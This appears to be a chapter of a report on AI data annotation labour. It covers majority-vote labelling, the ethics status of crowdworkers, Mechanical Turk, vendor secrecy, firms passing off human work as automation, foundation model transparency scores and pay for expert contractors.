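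In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". Some research they cite found that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They also describe Jury Learning, a method that lets a developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators and predicts its verdict. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

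Munir and colleagues also argue that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. This can only be true where most annotators are Western, white and male, or where the instructions already reflect such people's views. A vote among annotators in Nairobi will favour what most of them think. Their review covers papers selected for discussing how researchers choose annotators or handle disagreement, so it cannot show how often voting silences a particular group in datasets generally.

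### Why researchers want agreement

Researchers often merge labels even when they doubt that one answer is correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers in North America. All ten had annotated data, and nine had also managed annotation. Several believed some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they needed a single label for the next stage of the project. Most measured agreement between annotators and tried to raise it, because they felt outsiders would not otherwise accept the labels. Some of them acknowledged that high agreement does not make labels correct. Annotators may all misread an instruction in the same way.

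Seeking agreement between annotators can change what a dataset contains. One interviewee worked on trial transcripts, looking for gender stereotypes such as claims that a woman had wanted sex. Speakers interrupted each other constantly, and the annotators could not agree whether to mark such a claim once per exchange or each time it came up. The team chose once per exchange because agreement would be higher. A claim that a lawyer repeated several times within an exchange then counted once, although the repetition may be what sways a jury.

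Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed:

- the annotator made a mistake
- the instructions were unclear
- the item did not contain enough information
- the answer depended on personal values or beliefs
- the annotator was the wrong kind of judge for the task, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences

A majority vote works well for correcting scattered mistakes, but it doesn't fix unclear instructions, and when labellers' values differ, it just keeps the most common label.

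Researchers can tell a slip from a considered opinion by giving the same person the same item again some weeks later. Someone who slipped will often change their answer, while someone who really disagrees will probably repeat it. Researchers almost never report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found such a check in 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, or 0.07%.

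In rating tasks on subjects such as hate speech and political stance, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that half of the teams took a majority vote and a quarter kept the spread of answers. Keeping every answer under a code number for each labeller takes little effort, and anyone who wants the majority label can still calculate it. Error reduction is therefore a good reason to calculate a majority label, but not to delete the individual answers. Privacy is a better reason to delete them, since a long series of answers under one code number can reveal a good deal about the person who gave them.

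### Who decides what a label means

Even a file that keeps all five answers records only choices among categories that someone else wrote. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied how this works inside two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and the other in Sofia. They spent several weeks at the companies, observing the work and interviewing people involved in it.

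Clients set the categories, and managers passed them down to the annotators. Annotators who were unsure about an image could ask a reviewer or team leader, who might take the question to the client, but the client's interpretation prevailed. Because the client was paying, a good label was one that the client wanted. Annotators who saw a problem with a category had little power to change it. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang describe this as an imposition that people at the firms had largely come to see as natural.

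The fieldwork suggests that biased labels often have causes other than the prejudices of annotators, which earlier research had mostly blamed. If a client's form offers only "man" and "woman", an annotator who thinks a person in a photograph fits neither must still choose one, and the finished file will look as though the annotator agreed with the label.

Clients have good reasons to want control. They know what the model is for, and thousands of images are useless for training if every annotator sorts them in their own way. But annotators see far more of the images than the client does, so they are likely to notice first when a category does not work. Two firms also cannot represent the whole industry. Annotators at both could ask a supervisor in person, which many workers on microwork platforms cannot do.

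On those platforms, the threat of losing payment can control workers as a supervisor would. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which workers in the Global South put their own judgement aside and tried to guess what the requester wanted. If all five people who judge a comment do this, their answers are five guesses about the requester's opinion. Keeping every answer, including those that disagree with the majority, would not recover what these workers thought, because they never wrote it down.

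Managers can make the problem worse by treating all disagreement as carelessness. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec discuss a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay for it. When most people disagree about an item, unclear instructions are a more likely cause than carelessness.

Privacy and lack of space do little to explain why the requester's role in labelling goes unrecorded. Instructions contain no personal information about annotators and can go in an appendix or behind a link. Researchers release usable guidelines for only about a third of tasks, so readers usually cannot tell whether a strange label came from the annotator's judgement or from a rule the annotator had to follow. Munir and colleagues add that the small decisions workers make for themselves, such as how to crop an image, also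 go undocumented.

### Are annotators research subjects?

Before university researchers study people, an ethics board considers the risks to participants and how the researchers will obtain consent and protect privacy. People disagree about whether annotators are entitled to this review.

In the United States, whether annotators count as human subjects depends on a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person and analysing what they provide, or by using private information that identifies them. Annotators plainly interact with researchers, but it is harder to say whether a label is information about the annotator or about the thing labelled.

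In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, which first appeared in 2022, Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London argue that whether a crowdworker is a human subject depends on whom or what the data and the analysis are about. They therefore reject both the policy of institutions that treated all crowdworkers in machine learning as human subjects and that of institutions that held they rarely were. Someone who marks bicycles in photographs is only a worker, because they provide information about the photographs, while someone who rates jokes for a study of how humour changes with age is a human subject, because they provide information about themselves.

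Many projects do not fit either description for long. The same workers may do both kinds of task, and machine-learning researchers often settle on a question only after collecting the data. Kaushik, Lipton and London also identify a loophole. Suppose one team pays people to label comments for a paper about the comments, then publishes the data with the workers' ages but not their names. A second team uses the file to study how age affects the labels. That analysis is about the workers, but the second team never deals with them and cannot identify them. It is possible that neither team needs ethics review, although a single team that did both parts would.

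In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Boaz Shmueli, Jan Fell, Soumya Ray and Lun-Wei Ku argue that the rule was not written with online crowdsourcing in mind, so a task may fall outside its definition and still harm someone. Labelling violent or hateful text can cause distress, and writing new text for a dataset can reveal private facts about the writer. They recommend that researchers assess such risks using the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document that the American rules are based on: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

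The two papers are compatible. Under Kaushik, Lipton and London's reading of the rule, a person who labels descriptions of torture may not be a research subject, but may still need the warning and the freedom to stop that a subject would normally get. However, an ethics board's review would not settle who employs the annotator or whether the work is steady, and much commercial annotation never goes before a board.

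Conferences have tried to cover some of this with checklists. The NeurIPS checklist has a single question on crowdsourcing and human subjects, which asks for the instructions and details of any pay. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on testing language models, answers that the question does not apply because its labels were "part of internal artifact review rather than a human-subjects study". That is reasonable if the researchers did the labelling themselves, but it would not be a sufficient answer from a team that had hired crowdworkers, because the question covers crowdsourcing whether or not the workers count as human subjects.

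The guidelines to the same checklist call for paying workers at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". It is unclear whether the collector is the researcher or the worker, and the minimum wage in their countries could differ by several dollars an hour. The need for ethics approval also varies by country, according to the guidelines reproduced in *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of research.

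These rules give researchers an incentive to publish only majority labels. A team that keeps each annotator's answers, along with details such as age or ethnic background, can check whether a majority vote has overruled a particular group. But analysing those differences makes the research partly about the annotators, which strengthens the case for ethics review. A team that publishes only majority labels can more easily say that its research is about comments, even though its annotators had to read the same abuse.

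## How do platforms, contracts and companies keep data workers out of sight?

Researchers who buy labels online often can't describe the labellers because the platform shows so little about them. *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015; first published online in 2013) explains how this happens on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Lilly Irani, a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego, spent four years around the crowdsourcing business, attending its conferences, interviewing executives and helping to run a website for Mechanical Turk workers.

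### What a requester sees

A requester on Mechanical Turk describes a task, sets a price and posts it through a web form or a few lines of code. At the time of Irani's study, requesters could limit a task to workers who lived in certain countries, had passed a test, or had a high share of their earlier work approved. The requester received the results as a spreadsheet or directly into a program. Each result included a string of letters and numbers that identified the worker, and the time the worker took between accepting the task and submitting it. The requester could then refuse to pay without giving a reason.

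Workers saw a list of tasks, each with a short description, a price, a sample and the name the requester chose to display. Amazon's site did not let them filter out bad requesters. An employee of a crowdsourcing startup told Irani that Amazon had little reason to change this, because workers were plentiful while employers had to be persuaded to learn the system.

Amazon built Mechanical Turk because its shop had many duplicate product pages and its engineers had failed to write software that could find them. On the website, people all over the world could check the pages for a small payment each. Irani points out that this let Amazon keep the organisation it had hoped to fit AI into. A program that sends a request to another program needs only the answer, and Mechanical Turk delivered people's answers in the same form as a program's.

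Low pay also discourages contact between requesters and workers. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned large numbers of tasks, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay. If a task pays five cents and the requester's time is worth $60 an hour, three seconds of reading cost as much as the task. A requester with 10,000 workers at these rates will leave most decisions to software, which compares answers with known ones and blocks people who score badly. Workers would therefore be anonymous to the requester even if the requester had nothing to hide.

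Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Mechanical Turk, defended the design to Irani in 2009, saying that showing requesters so little reduced the number of decisions they had to make and protected workers from discrimination by race or gender. The concern about discrimination is reasonable. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues studied TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites that show workers' profiles, and found that customers' reviews were correlated with workers' perceived race and gender.

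Mechanical Turk only partly prevented discrimination, though, since requesters could still exclude whole countries. Irani heard a group of young engineers joke that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indian workers who had misreported where they lived. The ID strings weren't fully anonymous either, as Lease, Hullman and colleagues reported in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013). The same strings appeared on public Amazon customer profiles, some of which showed a real name. The risk of discrimination is a good reason to hide names and photographs, but it doesn't justify letting requesters refuse payment without an explanation, which they could give to an anonymous worker just as easily.

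### Innovators instead of managers

Irani's main argument is about how requesters see themselves. Technology companies liked to think of their offices as creative places where colleagues were equals, but somebody still had to do the tedious work. Irani retells a story from the blogger Stig Hammond, whose company had a program for sorting incoming email. When it broke, Hammond gave the sorting to Wamique, a well-regarded member of the support staff, and felt bad about it. The office began to call Wamique the "Human API", after the standard commands that let one program use another.

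Mechanical Turk lets a manager send data work to people outside the company. The manager no longer has to give a dull job to a colleague, and the remaining work is writing code and reading spreadsheets, which feels like engineering. Irani concludes that people who in effect run "global data factories" can think of themselves as innovators among equals.

Microwork companies also had a financial reason to play down their workers. At an industry panel that Irani describes, a startup's chief executive wondered aloud whether the company was a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software had "a higher multiplier in the market". Investors often estimate a company's value as

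value = multiplier × revenue,

so a company with $10 million in revenue would be worth $20 million at a multiplier of two and $60 million at a multiplier of six. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how much a founder could gain by presenting the same workforce as part of a technology.

Amazon was open about the fact that people did the work on Mechanical Turk. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, introduced it in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", and the company advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". Mechanical Turk is named after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Requesters therefore knew that people did the work, but they learned almost nothing about any particular worker.

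Requesters' ignorance about the workers made it easier to dismiss doubts about pay. Irani heard requesters and executives defend pay that was often below the American minimum wage. Some said that nobody forced people to do the tasks, others that workers did them for fun, and others that workers lived in countries where the money went far. But most workers were then in the United States, and a significant minority relied on the site as a main source of income.

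Irani bases the wider argument on conversations, a few formal interviews, public talks and a close reading of the software. This evidence shows convincingly that the interface removes most occasions for dealing with workers as people. It is weaker evidence that the interface changes how employers see themselves, because programmers who already thought of themselves as innovators may have found Mechanical Turk convenient. Programmers also ignore the technicians who maintain the servers they rent, yet those technicians may have secure, well-paid jobs. A platform could test the argument by showing workers' profiles to half the employers who use it, then comparing how the two groups describe their role and how often they refuse payment.

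### Where information stops in the contracting chain

Large AI developers also buy data work through vendors. When GlobalLogic gets raters for Google from a staffing firm, three contracts link Google to each rater. Google and the rater have no contract with each other, so what each knows about the other depends on what the companies between them pass on.

A developer's own contracts may legally prevent it from answering questions about its data suppliers, even if it wants to. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs says it cannot name the companies from which it licenses data because of "contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure". IBM gives the same reason for not revealing what it pays one of its data suppliers. These contracts cover existing data rather than new annotation.

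Vendors conceal the client's name from their workers. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI gave its clients' projects code names, such as "Xylophone" for work on a chatbot for Elon Musk's company xAI. Scale had also left thousands of pages about projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some contractors told reporters they could easily guess the client, in some cases by asking the chatbot they were testing what it was. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of the documents.

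The Scale case suggests that code names keep clients out of the public record more effectively than they hide them from workers. A contractor who has guessed the client still has no official proof, and one who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to tell a journalist or a future employer.

Some workers do not learn what the job is until they start. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that a recruiter had contacted Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, on LinkedIn about a job as a "writing analyst". Sawyer expected to write, but learned on the first day that the job was to rate and moderate text produced by Google's AI. Google told the newspaper that the ratings are one of many measurements and do not directly affect its models. It also said that its suppliers employ the raters. Under this arrangement, a developer can refer questions about raters' employment to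 another company.

Instructions pass down these chains much more easily than information about workers passes up. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied an outsourcing firm in Argentina and three platforms used by workers in Venezuela. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and requesters. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a combination of ideas, practices and objects that keeps a power relation in place.

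The requesters' view of the data prevailed, as it had at the labelling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Miceli and Posada attribute this partly to workers' need for the income, and partly to software and performance scores that left little room for other interpretations. If this is right, workers can be kept silent without anyone planning it. The client may only want to protect a product, and the vendor may only want to keep the client, while workers have good reason not to risk their income by complaining. But Venezuela was in a severe economic crisis, so its workers probably depended more on the platforms than annotators in richer countries did.

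Outsiders can trace an annotation supply chain when the companies in it cooperate. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers on working conditions, examined Humans in the Loop (HITL), which supplies annotation partly through subcontractors. Although some of the subcontractors and workers were in places affected by conflict, the subcontractors attended meetings and provided evidence, and workers described their experiences. Fairwork still calls AI supply chains "complex and opaque". HITL is also easier to examine than most vendors because it presents itself as a social enterprise and so has more to gain from an outside inspection.

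Confidentiality can be legitimate, since annotators may see unreleased products or private medical records. But protecting patients does not require workers to conceal the name of their employer's client. The need to protect a product also weakens once it is on sale, yet an agreement with no end date still binds the worker.

### Human work sold as automation

Some companies have gone further and sold people's work as the work of a machine. The American company Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that some of these workers were in the Philippines. Presto settled the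 case without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

Nate, a shopping app, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any shopping website, and raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and falsely told employees that the rate was a trade secret.

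These cases show that a company can profit by denying that its workers exist, though they are not strictly about annotation, because purchasing assistants and order-takers do not always produce training data. Both cases concern what the companies told investors. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so an order-taker in the Philippines whose employer called the work "AI" would need a different legal claim, such as one about pay.

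Companies can use people where software fails without deceiving anyone. Irani describes how the robotics company Willow Garage used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" house-cleaning robots recognise objects. Its researchers said openly that the workers could "help us bridge the gap" until AI improved. A company that describes such work honestly may avoid fraud, but it can still leave the workers uncredited.

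### What AI companies disclose

Most developers of large models acknowledge that people helped make their data, but they seldom say more about these people. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* quotes Amazon as listing "human creation/ annotation" among its data sources, and OpenAI's documents mention "human trainers".

The best comparison between companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published three times. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The Index lists 100 kinds of information, called indicators, and gives a company one point for each that it discloses adequately.

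| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had a separate group of indicators for data labour. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the wages paid for this work as an example of what the Index covered. Other indicators covered workers' locations and legal protections. In 2023 companies earned only 17% of the available points on data labour.

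Scores rose in 2024, partly because the Index team began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. Human labour was one of three areas in which companies disclosed the most new information. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that several of them had clarified that they used no human labour. Such disclosures are useful if true, but they don't show how annotators fare at companies that do use them.

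The 2025 edition of the Index changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy and added four companies it had not scored before, so the fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. But companies did cooperate less. Only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

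Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 34 concern the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of these 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. One of the 34 covers the pay, location and protections of workers who produce data. The table shows how eight of the 13 companies scored on it.

| Company | Score | Basis for the score |
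|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1 | In-house team in Israel earning $60,000 to $150,000 |
| IBM | 1 | Says it acquired no new human-generated data |
| Writer | 1 | Says it is not aware of its suppliers' labour practices |
| Anthropic | 0 | Wellbeing standards for vendors, but nothing on pay levels |
| Google | 0 | General guidelines, but nothing on its main model |
| OpenAI | 0 | Not disclosed |
| Midjourney | 0 | No points on any input |
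| Mistral | 0 | No points on any input |

A company can get the point on this indicator without treating its annotators well or saying much about them. Writer, which makes AI for businesses, admitted that it did not know what its annotators earned, and the rules give the point for such an admission. Yet it could describe the work in detail. It said that annotators had ranked answers for helpfulness and accuracy after "detailed onboarding", and that medical and legal specialists had labelled records and documents. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* also lists 20 million preference pairs among the training data.

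IBM received its point on the labour indicator because it reported no new human-generated data, so the question did not apply. But Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists "Scale", presumably Scale AI, among the companies from which IBM licenses data. If people were paid to make that data, the indicator does not cover them, because IBM licensed existing data instead of commissioning new work. IBM also generated training data with other companies' models, and the indicator does not cover the people who labelled data for those models.

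AI21 gave the most informative answer of the eight, but the assessors noted that it mentioned no specific labour protections. The pay range covers only AI21's own team, although the company also uses outside organisations to filter data and test its models.

Anthropic scored zero, although it published more about protections than Writer did. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's commitment to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", and a contract that requires vendors to meet minimum standards for crowd workers' wellbeing. But the 2025 indicator combines pay, location and protections, and Anthropic did not disclose pay. Earlier editions scored wages and protections separately, so a company could earn a point for one without the other.

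In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google describes guidelines that it developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. They include paying workers more than the local living wage. Google did not say whether everyone who worked on Gemini 2.5, the model under assessment, was paid that much. OpenAI submitted its own report, but the entry on labour in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reads only "Not disclosed" and gives no reason.

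The labour indicator is therefore a poor way to rank companies. The answers are more useful than the scores because they show that some developers don't know how their annotators are treated and that others won't disclose this.

### Do companies hide workers on purpose?

Much of the secrecy is deliberate, because companies choose to sign confidentiality agreements and use code names. Whether they intend to hide the workers is harder to show, because the same measures also hide products and suppliers.

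If the allegations are true, Nate is the clearest example of a company intending to hide its workers. The case also shows why outsiders should not automatically accept "trade secret" as an explanation. Irani gives an older example from Google, where an employee lost their job after trying to interview and document the people who scanned books, whom the company kept apart from other staff. Irani accepts that the dismissal might look like punishment for a security breach, but argues that the story also threatened Google's image as a friendly workplace built on trust. One dismissal is not enough evidence to tell which of these mattered more to Google.

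The Transparency Index provides some evidence that companies do not single out workers for secrecy. OpenAI also answered "Not disclosed" when the Index team asked about its chips and its use of energy and water. Anthropic called the sources of its human-generated data "proprietary", and gave the same reason for withholding the size and languages of its datasets. It is hard to infer why a company withholds information about labour when it withholds nearly everything else too.

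A small calculation shows how little. Suppose a company that wants to hide its workers would refuse to answer the labour question 95% of the time, and a company that keeps all its methods secret would refuse 90% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the company wants to hide its workers by only

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06.

Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before the refusal should now put the chance of deliberate hiding at just over 51%.

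The companies' stated reasons are plausible for some kinds of information. Google says details about training data would give attackers a "roadmap" for manipulating it. For example, someone who knew which vendor supplied Google's human feedback could apply for a job there and submit bad answers. A competitor could use the names of Anthropic's vendors to hire the same specialists, and might learn from detailed instructions which skills a company is trying to teach its next model.

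Neither reason justifies withholding everything about labour. Companies do not have to give the Index anyone's name, and they need to list only the countries where at least a quarter of the workers live. Google could publish the lowest hourly wage on a project without helping an attacker. Pay is more commercially sensitive, because a competitor could offer slightly more. But a company could give a broad range, as AI21 did. AI21's salaries also make it look good, which suggests companies find it easier to disclose pay when the figures will not embarrass them.

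Indifference also explains some of the silence. Writer's answer fits a buyer that checks the quality of its data but never asks about wages. Companies may also have a legal reason not to ask. In the United States, a company that controls the pay and conditions of a contractor's staff risks being treated as their joint employer, with duties towards them, so its lawyers may prefer that it not get involved. This is a guess about the companies' motives, since none of them gave this reason to the Index.

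For ordinary annotation, the evidence suggests that companies deliberately keep their suppliers and methods secret and are indifferent to whether anyone knows about the workers. It does not establish a general plan to hide the workers. Indifference has become a weaker excuse since 2024, when the Index team first asked companies to submit reports that covered wages and working conditions. A company that has received these questions and still publishes nothing has decided not to answer, whatever its reason.

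## Has the new value placed on data raised the standing of those who label it?

In interviews in 2020, AI practitioners described data work as unrewarding. Within two years, a prominent researcher was urging engineers to improve their data instead of their models, and a leading conference had opened a track for papers about datasets. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for part of an annotation company. If annotators had low standing only because the field neglected data, these changes should have helped them.

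### Data-centric AI

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab, began to promote "data-centric AI" in March 2021. MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* quotes his definition of it as "the discipline of systematically engineering the data" that an AI system needs. Ng proposed that developers hold the code fixed and improve the data, since for many practical uses they could already download a good enough model.

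In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), a talk for engineers, Ng describes a steel plant that wanted software to recognise 39 kinds of defect. The software was right 76% of the time, and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams adjusted the model for months without improving it. An engineer from Ng's company, Landing AI, then raised its accuracy above 90% in about two weeks by working on the data. One problem was that only about 30 of the 10,000 images showed specks of lubricant, and two labellers drew boxes around them in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but together they gave the model contradictory examples. The engineer asked one labeller to follow the other's method.

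Ng supports this with a result from learning theory. In some cases, a model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m when the labels are noisy and to 1/m when they follow a consistent rule, where m is the number of training examples. Going from 100 images to 400 would then halve the error with noisy labels but cut it to a quarter with consistent ones.

Ng's method gives labellers more say than a majority vote does. He recommends having two people label the same images to find out where they disagree, then having them agree on a rule and write it into the instructions. But the aim is still a single answer, and Ng says almost any standard is better than none. This is sensible for scratches on pills, but for abusive comments it could mean telling annotators who are insulted by the comments to label them the way everyone else does.

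The steel story credits an engineer and a software tool, and presents the labellers as the source of the inconsistency. Ng does want specialists to have a larger part, for example by having cell biologists label images of cells. An article in his newsletter about ordinary annotators, *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, reported pay from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States, and argued for treating annotation "less like gig work and more like a profession". But the data-centric method does not address wages or careers, so a company can follow all of Ng's advice without changing either.

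Annotation companies soon adopted the slogan. Scale AI's *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021) turns the title of the 2020 interview study into a sales pitch, promising that customers can "focus on the model work, not the data work". Scale presented data work as essential, but also as something engineers would rather leave to other people.

### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that the conference had been accepting fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed new datasets, and that it gave researchers too little incentive to work on data. The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, according to their *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*.

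Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) also gives the track's 2024 acceptance rate as 25.3%, almost the same as the main track's 25.8%. Since 2022 these papers have appeared in the main proceedings, so a researcher can list one as a full NeurIPS publication. This has raised the prestige of people who design datasets. NeurIPS (2026) now lists the 2009 ImageNet paper as an example of work that belongs in the track.

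The gain is smaller for training data than the totals suggest. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, according to NeurIPS, which means that much of the growth comes from interest in testing models. The organisers renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets for 2026 and explained that datasets would no longer be "endpoints in themselves". A paper that offers training data must now show that the data improves results on a stated task. This spares reviewers large datasets with no clear use, but it also requires researchers to prove a dataset's worth through a model's score. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, who ran the track in 2025, acknowledged in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that new algorithms still often take "center stage".

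Documentation requirements now cover labellers' work more fully. In 2025 few researchers filled in the optional fields that describe how they had collected their data. For 2026 NeurIPS made a set of these fields compulsory and warned that it might reject papers without them. Researchers must report the instructions they gave annotators, their quality checks, and the "human teams, synthetic agents and platforms" they used. Earlier audits found that about half of papers gave no information on instructions, so enforcement would make a noticeable difference. But none of the listed fields covers what the annotators earned or who they were. Papers still credit the dataset's designers as authors, but describe its labellers in the same field as the software.

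### What investors pay for

Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI in June 2025. The deal valued the company at $29 billion, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Because Meta was paying for an executive as well as an annotation business, the price is a poor guide to how much it valued labels.

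Scale has since turned towards other work. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment as a move towards selling AI to businesses. In December 2026 Scale confirmed that it had cut jobs, reportedly dozens, in the team that supplies data to leading AI developers (Faisal, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, 2026). The company said it was still investing in that business.

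Its rivals have grown quickly. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, more than Scale, and that revenue had tripled to $300 million at Turing, which supplies programmers and other experts. The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment service. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a financial document obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models.

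In July 2026 Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That would have made each founder worth about $4.3 billion, according to Nieva's *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (2026). Snorkel AI, which sells training data made by experts and software together, raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026).

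Both valuations are about ten times the company's annualised revenue, which was roughly $2 billion for Mercor and $350 million for Snorkel. Founders of microwork companies once worried that investors would value a labour business far below a software business. Investors now pay software-like prices for companies that openly advertise their doctors and lawyers. These companies therefore have one less financial reason to hide that people do the work, but they still have reasons to hide whose model the work is for.

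### The expert tier

AI developers have spent billions of dollars on rubrics written by professionals. Pay for this work varies greatly. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Malone puts specialists' rates at $100 an hour or more (*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, 2026). One radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week (EconoTimes, *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, 2026).

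An advertised hourly rate does not show what people earn, because it leaves out how many hours they get. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue and has said that some 30,000 professionals work through it each week. For the first half of 2026 that gives a rough average of

($614 million × 2/3) ÷ (26 weeks × 30,000 people) ≈ $525 a week.

At $100 an hour, this is little more than five hours' work. Some contractors want only a few hours alongside another job, and the number of workers may have changed during the year, so the average is a poor guide to what any individual earns. But with an average this low, probably few of them are earning a lawyer's income from this work.

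The journalist Josh Dzieza followed several such workers for The Verge and New York Magazine. He calls one of them Katya, a pseudonym, because she feared retaliation. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's report, describes how she lost her career in content marketing as AI took over the work, then saw an ad for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. The ad led her to Mercor, where an AI system called Melvin interviewed her by webcam. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

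Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers called the customer "the client" and never said whose AI it was. Katya enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed.

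Ordinary annotators in the United States report similar insecurity. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list waiting for work, unpaid training and sudden loss of access among their problems. Expert contractors earn much more per hour, and their tasks are longer and often more interesting, but they have little advantage in job security or in knowing whom they work for. A cancelled project is a minor setback for a radiologist with a hospital post, but it wasn't for Katya, whose tasks were also skilled. A worker's security therefore depends heavily on having another source of income.

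### Pay cuts and employment status

The line between experts and ordinary annotators is also less clear inside these companies than their advertising suggests. In late 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Contractors said they had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. Mercor offered them a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour, $5 less than Musen had paid, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong.

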